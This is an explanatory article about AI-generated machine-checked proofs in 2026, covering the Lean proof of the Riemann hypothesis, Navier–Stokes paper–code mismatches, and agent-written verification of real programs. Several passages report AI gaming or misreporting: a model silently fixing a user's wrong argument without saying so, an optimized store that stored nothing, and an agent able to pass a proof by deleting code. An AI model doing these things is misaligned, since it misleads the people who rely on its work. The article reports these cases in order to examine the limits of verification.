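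To check whether the code proved the right statement, the community wrote a file containing only Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Two tools, comparator and a similar feature of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. A library with its own fake `riemannZeta` would have failed this test.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked which axioms the proof used. He examined five theorems in the library, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a related family of functions. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A hidden `sorry` or an extra axiom anywhere in the argument would have appeared in the list of axioms. Claude had worked on the proof and also helped Rubinstein check it,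 through Claude Code, but he published his scripts for anyone to rerun, and other people obtained the same results with their own scripts.

Finally, the community had to rule out a fault in the kernel. They ran several checkers on the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and programs that outsiders had written in different languages. Malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have affected these checks, because the export contained only the proof. Rubinstein separately ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems depend on, and it found no errors. Con-leche and con-ron, which have been proved never to accept a false proof, also accepted the exported proof. A false proof would have had to exploit a different fault in each of the independently written checkers and get past these two programs as well.

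On 21 November, the day after Alpöge released the code, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof were correct. Checking the proof by reading it would have taken far longer. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in the draft.

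Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of the Lean proof on 25 November. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Lean's paranoid mode on the 76,000-line version. After five hours, comparator had confirmed that the statements were the right ones, and all six kernels had accepted the proof: Lean's own, its hardened version, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. He ran these checks without the sandbox because his university's computers didn't allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with it on.

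## Autumn 2026: what mathematicians still lack when a proof has been checked

The checks on the Riemann proof settled whether the hypothesis is true but did much less to help mathematicians understand why, and Alpöge had not released a paper that explained it. Other AI results that autumn came with papers, but readers had to find out whether the Lean code supported the papers' arguments.

### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

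The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed or its rate of change becomes infinite. They call this blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered a million dollars for a solution to each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case that the official problem includes. It also announced blowup without any outside force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Both results came with a paper and Lean code.

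Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its code. They begin with a much smaller example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a bad proof of it, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and adds that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A proof of this kind is short:

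```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line gives the factorization, and `ring` confirms it by multiplying out. The last line uses the facts that squares are never negative and that x + 1 isn't negative here. With the wrong factorization, `ring` would fail, so a model that keeps editing until Lean accepts the file has to correct the mistake, whether or not it tells the user.

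Here the translator keeps the statement but changes the argument, whereas in the silent corrections described earlier it turned a false statement into a true one. Lean's check still establishes that the theorem is true, but someone who wanted to check their own proof learns nothing about it and may wrongly conclude that it is correct.

### Four derivatives or five

The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. Part of the argument has to invert an operation N, which takes a function of two periodic variables and gives its rate of change in a fixed direction. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m, given a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

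The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and a larger |k| means a faster oscillation. Roughly:

- If the derivatives of F are bounded up to order m + 4, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
- Undoing N enlarges a wave by a factor of |k| at most.
- Taking m derivatives enlarges it by a factor of |k|ᵐ at most.

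What remains falls like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum over all k is finite for any power above 2, so a power of 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a power of 4, which requires another derivative.

A bound that requires more derivatives is weaker, so Lean has not checked Lemma 8.6 as OpenAI wrote it. This doesn't affect the blowup theorem, because the functions are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, and Lean accepted a complete proof that uses five. It could matter to someone who applied the paper's lemma to a function with only m + 4 derivatives, assuming that Lean had checked it.

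Elsewhere the Lean proof uses a different argument. To prove that two solutions of the equations must be identical, OpenAI's paper bounds a term involving the pressure by citing a published theorem about operations called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem but has to use an extra derivative, and it ends with a different bound. Neither bound clearly implies the other. The Lean proof probably differs because an agent working in Lean can't cite a theorem from a book until somebody has proved it in Lean.

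Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean proof as a substitute for refereeing OpenAI's paper. They are right, although two examples can't show how much of the paper the Lean proof does follow. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Neither mismatch suggests an error in the paper, and the rough calculation above supports its four derivatives. Bastounis and colleagues also expect to find substantial mismatches in the Euler paper, but they have made only a preliminary examination of it.

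### Faithful translation and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can ever translate all mathematics faithfully. A simplified version of their example goes like this. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The equation looks too obvious to need checking, but n doesn't exist, because every natural number is itself plus 0. Lean accepts a translation anyway:

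```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ a b : ℕ, a + b ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 by convention if the set is empty. In Lean, n is therefore 0, r is 1, and the theorem is true. A faithful translator should have refused to translate the original text, because it is about a number that doesn't exist.

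In the general version, n is the smallest number for which a polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. Confirming that a particular n has no solution means ruling out infinitely many choices of x₁ to x₉, and there are infinitely many values of n to try. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every p, whether such an n exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). Even a program given those answers could not always determine whether n exists.

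The mathematics is sound, but it only rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every text anyone could write. It doesn't show how often a real translator makes mistakes. People have no general method for these polynomials either, so a human translator would fail the same test. In practice, an author who defines a smallest number normally has a proof that there is one, and a translator can ask for it. Mathlib's `Nat.find` function requires this proof. Similarly, no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, yet models have proved hard theorems.

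Experience with real translators is more informative. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its Atlas project had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote reactions from the Lean community's chat. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, in the algebraic geometry book, the agents had proved the parts already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These comments are about individual books and may not apply to all 26.

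### OpenAI's 722 papers

The release of 6 October raised a simpler problem, because much of it had no Lean code. OpenAI had given about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 722 papers on 372 of them, or about 9%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. They report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind to check without Lean.

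OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker reliably finds such sign errors, since a step with the wrong sign doesn't compile. OpenAI had warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

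A paper with Lean code can also contain such an error if the code covers only part of the paper. On Xena, Buzzard counts roughly 38 results whose code doesn't state the main theorem, so these still need a referee.

Reports disagree about how much of the release Lean has checked:

| Source | Date | Item counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus | 8 October | Papers verified in Lean | 162 of 722 (22%) |
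| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | Problems with a complete Lean proof | 42% of 372 (about 156) |
| Xena | 12 November | Papers with some Lean code | About 45% of 722 (about 325) |
| Xena | 12 November | Theorems with Lean code | 290 |

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A problem can have several papers, and theoretical computer science has 73 papers on 40 groups of problems. Counting "some Lean code" gives a higher figure than counting "a complete Lean proof", because some code proves only an intermediate result and not the paper's main theorem. The figures also depend on when they were reported, because OpenAI said it would keep adding code. The lowest figure comes from Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article. Since 162 is 44% of 372, which is close to the 42% reported two days later, the article may have compared a number of problems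 with the total number of papers.

None of these counts shows how many of the Lean statements are faithful. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements were faithful, and a month later this was still true for many of the papers.

### What a digested proof looks like

Mathematicians "digest" a proof by working out its main ideas well enough to explain them and use them elsewhere. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't provide this understanding.

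Early in September, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released proofs of blowup for three equations simpler than Navier–Stokes, one of which other mathematicians had already handled. All three proofs use an outside force. They had relied heavily on AI and formalized the work in Lean. They had also spent weeks rewriting what they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics" to make it readable. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) describes how Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call.

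Tao summarizes the strategy, which is due to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in a few lines. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the outside force, and N now stands for the whole equation. Start with a flow u₀ that needs the force f₀. Then add a correction u₁ that varies rapidly in space, chosen so that

N(u₀ + u₁) − N(u₀) ≈ 0.

The corrected flow needs almost the same force as before. The construction then keeps adding finer corrections. The flow develops a singularity if these corrections are large enough, and the total force stays smooth if the changes to it are small enough.

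This sketch leaves out nearly all the work and proves nothing, but it shows other mathematicians what to try next. Tao judged from it that the method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes. The Lean proof follows some version of the same strategy, but a reader would need a long time to extract that strategy from the code.

Alpöge released two more results on 20 November, the day he posted the Riemann proof. He, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force, and he and Buckmaster had proved the same for Navier–Stokes. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the three results from the most digested to the least. All three came with Lean proofs, so the order doesn't reflect how certain they are.

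The Euler proof comes first because it has a paper that people can read. The Navier–Stokes paper is only "technically human-readable", but the proof's strategy is clear. It starts with a computer calculation of an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution exists nearby. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean. Based on a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with highly symmetric functions. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it but noted that they could at least ask Alpöge about it.

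Rubinstein started on this immediately, writing a guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two simpler estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems and derives the main inequality from thirteen hypotheses, stated in the traditional language of the subject, none of which it fully proves.

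Rubinstein presents the guide as a working draft and lists what is still missing. The gaps are in the guide, not in the Lean proof. A number theorist can use the guide to see the proof's overall structure, and it works through the simplest case in full, but there was not yet a complete proof for people to read.

### Whether a certified answer is enough

A certified theorem has the reliability that Hales values most in mathematics, whether or not anyone understands its proof, and other people can build on it straight away. Number theorists have proved many results that depend on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the hypothesis is true. Now that the hypothesis has a proof, people can rely on the test without knowing why it is true. If a conditional result like this is already in Lean, combining it with Alpöge's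 theorem takes one line. To some extent, mathematicians have always built on theorems without understanding their proofs. Many used the classification of finite simple groups for decades without reading its 15,000-page proof, and the Lean proof gives them a better reason for trust than they had before.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has checked but doesn't think he knows them. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls believing them "basically an appeal to authority". He wants people to try to disprove a claim themselves because they learn from the attempt. One of his examples, from the mathematician David Bessis, is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third soon sees why it is impossible. When Lean checks the steps in place of a sceptical reader, someone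 who sees only that the proof passed has not worked through the objections such a reader would raise.

By Friedman's demanding standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite, including those in journals. A Lean proof also depends less on authority than a famous professor's word does, since dozens of people recompiled the Riemann proof on their own machines. But they still had to trust the checkers, and they learned nothing about prime numbers from recompiling it.

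In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) do not question the certainty of a checked proof. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use. Until recently, nobody could write an enormous logical proof without understanding its main ideas, so it was hard to have one without an intelligible proof as well. Language models can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution, which would need both kinds of proof. They point out that the Clay Institute wants a proof because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

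They also say that understanding without certainty is not enough. Their example is William Thurston's work on three-dimensional shapes. It contained a major insight, but two critics argued in 1993 that its incomplete proofs risked blocking progress. This supports Hales's side too, since people can safely develop an idea once they know the theorem behind it is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof normally lets a reader check the result without trusting anyone else. Very few people could do that with 17 million lines.

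Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it, and that the code they produce records that understanding. This is a good argument for formalizing proofs oneself, as Taylor also found, but it is much weaker when agents write millions of lines that nobody reads.

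A stronger objection is that an unreadable solution could leave a field worse off than no solution. Tao regards solving famous problems as a proxy for the real goal of insight. Engineers already simulate fluids well without an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, so much of its value lay in the methods people would have to invent to solve it. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of such methods. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter with a similar warning, that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

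This can happen without AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, after he had left academia and founded a start-up. He hoped somebody younger would write out the proof. He later realized that his claim had removed their reason to do so, since they would get little credit for it.

So far the harm is mostly a prediction, and the best-known case is evidence against it. OpenAI announced its own proof of blowup for the Euler equations in September, and Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu still produced a readable one by November. But that problem is famous enough to attract mathematicians regardless of who solves it first. Many of the other problems in OpenAI's October release have only a few specialists, who may prefer to work on problems that are still open. TechSpot reports that some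 mathematicians doubt they can build on the results without access to the model that found them. An advisory group had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and OpenAI declined.

### Reading and shortening proofs with models

The harm will depend partly on how quickly people can understand these proofs, and they now use models for that too. Models are particularly good at shortening Lean proofs because Lean checks every attempt. An agent can merge two lemmas or replace a hundred lines with a theorem from Mathlib, and if Lean still accepts the same final statement, the proof is still correct. Hales reports that pruning cut the Lean proof for sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The Riemann proof shrank far more, but its shortest version isn't the easiest to read, and the edition meant for readers is about four times as long.

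Models can also compare a paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues already suspected the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 when they asked GPT-6 Astra about it. In less than four minutes, it found the two versions, traced the extra derivative to the sum over waves, and gave the line numbers. It took about three minutes on the pressure bound. The researchers found checking such mismatches by hand delicate and very slow, so a model could save referees a lot of time by showing them where to look.

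Explanations are harder to get right because no program can check them as Lean checks a proof. A model can misdescribe a Lean proof in prose, just as it can mistranslate prose into Lean. Someone could test part of Rubinstein's guide by stating its thirteen hypotheses in Lean and deriving them from the existing proof. That would show the hypotheses are true, but only readers can judge whether they make the proof easier to understand. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences for mathematicians to work through the major AI results together.

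## 2026: machine-checked proofs about real programs

The models that wrote millions of lines of Lean for mathematicians can also write proofs about programs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that verification had been rare because, for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would rule them out. The seL4 microkernel had needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of C, and he guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. Developers also have little incentive to pay for proofs, because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

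Language models make proofs easier to write, and their mistakes in proofs do little harm because a proof checker catches them. They also produce a lot of code that somebody has to check. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, and he imagined programmers ignoring AI-written code as they now ignore the machine code from a compiler. He expected the hard part to become writing the right specification, which is still much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

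At the time, models could do this mostly for short programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested models on about 12,500 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so these figures don't rank them precisely. But Dafny and Verus pass each claim to an automated solver that fills in many of the steps, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself. On an older Dafny test that supplied the program and asked only for the proof, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

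### Compressing a file and getting it back

One of the first larger programs was lean-zip, which AI agents wrote in Lean. It compresses data in the format of zlib, a C library that a huge number of programs use. Its main theorem is that decompression returns the original data. With simplified names, and `sorry` in place of the proof, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (h : data.size < 1024^3) :
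    decompress (compress data) = .ok data := sorry
```

Here `data` is any string of bytes shorter than one gigabyte, and `.ok data` means that decompression succeeded and returned `data`. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing. In 105 million runs on generated inputs, the application code never read or wrote outside its memory, according to a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes. The fuzzing did expose two bugs elsewhere. One allowed an attacker to make the program unusable, in a part for which nobody had written a specification. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct, so the overflow doesn't contradict the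 theorem, but an attacker who can exploit it won't care about the distinction.

### Optimizing without reading the code

De Moura, who created Lean, argues that a proof lets agents optimize a program as aggressively as they like. A team keeps a simple, slow version as the specification and requires a proof that the fast version always gives the same result. A small example is adding up the numbers from 1 to n:

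```lean
def slowSum : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => slowSum n + (n + 1)

def fastSum (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n * (n + 1) / 2

theorem fastSum_correct (n : ℕ) : fastSum n = slowSum n := sorry
```

`slowSum` adds the numbers one at a time, so it needs a billion additions when n is a billion. `fastSum` needs only one addition, one multiplication and one division. A person can easily see that `slowSum` is right, and a proof of the theorem shows that `fastSum` is right too. An agent could replace `fastSum` with something far less readable, and nobody would need to understand it as long as Lean accepted a new proof.

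Without a proof, an agent asked to make a program faster can produce something like the key-value store that stored nothing. Even with a proof, the agent can change anything the theorem doesn't cover. For example, `fastSum_correct` places no limit on memory use. In cryptography, optimized code could give the right results and still leak a secret key through the time it takes to run.

### Proofs with people in charge

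In the first half of 2026, researchers used agents for most of the proof work but made the main decisions themselves. Slides from Lean describe how Ilya Sergey, at the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker examines a program before it runs and rejects unsafe uses of references to data, such as changing a value while another part of the program still relies on it. Sergey's proof is about the checker's rules and is 39,000 lines of Lean.

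The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, a speedup of about four or five times. Claude repaired broken proofs, copied patterns from one case to others and handled the routine cases, but a person still had to come up with new proof strategies. Reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues verified existing C code from a widely used compression library. Agents wrote the Rocq proofs, taking 1,595 sessions for the function `lzma_decode`, while people controlled the models and specifications. The proofs establish memory safety and partial functional correctness, which means that if a function finishes, its result agrees with the researchers' model. Both properties depend on stated conditions about how other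 code calls the function. The work also exposed undefined behaviour when the decoder receives no input.

Attempting a proof can expose a bug before any code exists. A team working on the blockchain Monad started with only a written design for ensuring that accounts can pay their transaction fees. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the first bug, in a rule that checked only the sender's balance, turned up within a few weeks of modelling the design in Rocq. The first proof was about the model, so it couldn't rule out mistakes in the eventual program. The team later proved that the C++ function that carries out the checks is equivalent to the model.

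By autumn, finding bugs this way could take very little effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize, mostly in Lean, the code of a toolkit for building agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes fixing bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, call the bugs real but note that such a run doesn't prove that the code is correct.

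### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much bigger project, done with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody had written specifications for these libraries, so the researchers used their fuzz tests instead.

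Many open-source projects already maintain such tests for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs them continuously. The main part of each test is a harness, a short function that receives some bytes and passes them to the library. Here is a toy library function in C, followed by its harness:

```c
uint8_t tag[16];

void read_tag(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint16_t n = size;
  if (n <= 16) memcpy(tag, data, size);
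}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  read_tag(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

The function `read_tag` should copy its input into a 16-byte space if the input fits. But it stores the input's length in `n`, a 16-bit number that can't exceed 65,535. If the input has 65,536 bytes, `n` wraps around to 0 and passes the check, and `memcpy` then writes all 65,536 bytes into the 16-byte space. A fuzzer that mostly tries short inputs could run for years without finding this bug.

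Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the system turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple set of instructions. It also adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something undefined.
2. The system combines this program with Theorem's formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the fuzz test always passes. Nobody writes any part of this theorem by hand.
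3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug instead, it patches the library. The system then generates a new theorem about the patched program for Claude to prove.

The exact property is that the program always finishes normally on inputs below 64 MB, without violating memory safety or failing an assertion. This must hold for every operating system response and memory layout that the models allow. The number of possible inputs has about 160 million digits, so fuzzing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and the researchers could raise it by generating and proving a new theorem.

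The extra checks in the first step make the theorem much stronger. When a C program reads one byte past the end of an array, it often doesn't crash but gets whatever is stored there, which could be part of somebody's password. With the checks, this counts as a crash, so proving that the program never crashes also proves that it never makes such a read. Developers usually leave the checks out of the version they release because the checks slow it down. The released version is therefore a different program from the one in the proof, even though both come from the same source code.

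### How a failed proof exposes a bug

To prove the toy harness safe, Claude would have to show that `memcpy` never writes more than 16 bytes. The program only reaches that line when `n` is at most 16, so Claude would need to show that `size` is then at most 16 too. This doesn't follow, because `n` is the remainder when `size` is divided by 65,536. The smallest exception is a `size` of 65,536, the input length that triggers the bug. Examining the step that fails leads to such a length, which a fuzzer would have to find by chance.

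Claude found hundreds of bugs this way, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and says the project also found logic errors.

An agent that can change the program can easily cheat. If Claude deleted the body of `read_tag`, the harness would never crash and the theorem would be simple to prove. The researchers therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. In the toy example, a good patch would come with a proof that the function still treats every input shorter than 65,536 bytes as before. Deleting the body would make that proof impossible because it would change the result for short inputs.

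Some harnesses test for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library might compress its input, decompress the result and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. Proving that this harness never crashes shows the same kind of property as the lean-zip theorem, but for a C library that people already use. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the format. This is a stronger property because the code has to follow a published standard as well as recover the original input.

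### Why the proofs are about machine code

A proof about C source code needs a formal definition of C, which is hard to get right, and usually assumes that the compiler is correct. A proof about machine code avoids both problems. It instead needs a model of the processor, which is simpler than a definition of C. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that one such model works for programs written in any language.

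The trusted base is still substantial. Someone who relies on one of these proofs has to trust that the harness and theorem express what they want, that Theorem's models match real processors and Linux, and that Rocq and the computer running it work properly. They don't have to trust Claude or the compiler.

The main disadvantage is the length of the proofs. OpenNET reports that a typical one takes about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude wrote proofs for 239 harnesses. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines and Keles at a billion. At 600,000 lines each, the proofs would total about 143 million lines, so OpenNET's figure is much more plausible.

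The theorems cover only the library calls that each harness makes, so a library could still crash when another program uses it differently. The models are limited to programs that do one thing at a time and contain all the library code they need in a single file. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not on RISC-V.

### An ordinary Linux program on x86

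A week later, two security companies, Zellic and V12, released a proof for x86, the processor design in most servers and many personal computers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover, from start to finish, an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The companies had begun in mid-September and built their model of x86 and Linux in Lean, using leading AI models under expert guidance.

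The property is that every run that reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, ends in a specified way. The proof covers memory allocation, reading input, writing output and the final exit. It doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck before it reaches `main`, but it restricts what the program can do in that case, such as what it can write to the screen.

The code that runs before `main` is surprisingly complicated. In an ordinary C program, glibc first examines the processor and chooses versions of common functions optimized for it. Its version of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions with 45 jumps on the companies' processor. In musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, `strcmp` has 14 instructions with 4 jumps on RISC-V. A program using glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before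 `main` as one using musl on RISC-V.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the processor is the same model as in the test machine, that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Leip describes the release as a research preview with proofs about a few programs. The release is good evidence that proofs about machine code are possible on common hardware. It doesn't show whether agents can produce them for hundreds of x86 libraries, where both the instructions and the start-up code are much harder to reason about.

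### Signal's encryption

A program can run without crashing and still leak its users' secrets. Google DeepMind targeted a security property of this kind in Signal, the encrypted messaging app. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, down to the machine instructions for ARM processors.

Signal changes its keys constantly. In a simplified version, each message has its own key, calculated from the previous one:

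kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

H is a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and each phone deletes a key after using it. Someone who steals k₅ therefore can't work backwards to k₄, so earlier messages stay secret. This property is called forward secrecy. The thief could otherwise calculate k₆ and every later key, so Signal regularly mixes fresh secrets into the calculation. After that, the thief can't read new messages, a property called post-compromise security.

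Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, as well as authentication (a message really comes from its apparent sender) and the secrecy of the handshake, in which two phones first agree on a key. Signal designed its current handshake to resist an attacker who records messages now and decrypts them years later with a quantum computer.

The paper uses two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a box that nobody can open without the key, and considers everything an attacker could do with the boxes and keys available. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and puts an upper limit on the chance that any feasible attack succeeds, assuming the basic cryptographic operations are secure. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The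 result about a future quantum attacker is narrower because it concerns only the secrecy of the handshake, and it assumes idealized encryption because it is symbolic.

A program can be insecure even if the protocol it implements is secure. For example, a program that skips one signature check could let an impostor in. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

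People controlled the specifications, which one agent wrote in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs by themselves, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million lines".

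Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, puts the code at 560 KB. Each ARM instruction of this kind takes four bytes, so the code has at most about 140,000 instructions, which means at least 46 lines of proof for each. That is roughly similar to the 33 lines per instruction for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, although the Signal properties are far more elaborate.

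The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a processor model that readers have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is nearly five times the length of the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, which few people seem to have checked. However, the processor model is reusable, and anyone can test it against a real chip.

As a check, the team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents proved that each version violates one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is more convincing evidence of a bug than a failure to prove the program secure, since an agent can fail on a correct program too. The two proofs also show that the theorems are strong enough to exclude these past mistakes. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. They found no new flaws in the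 parts the proof covered, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

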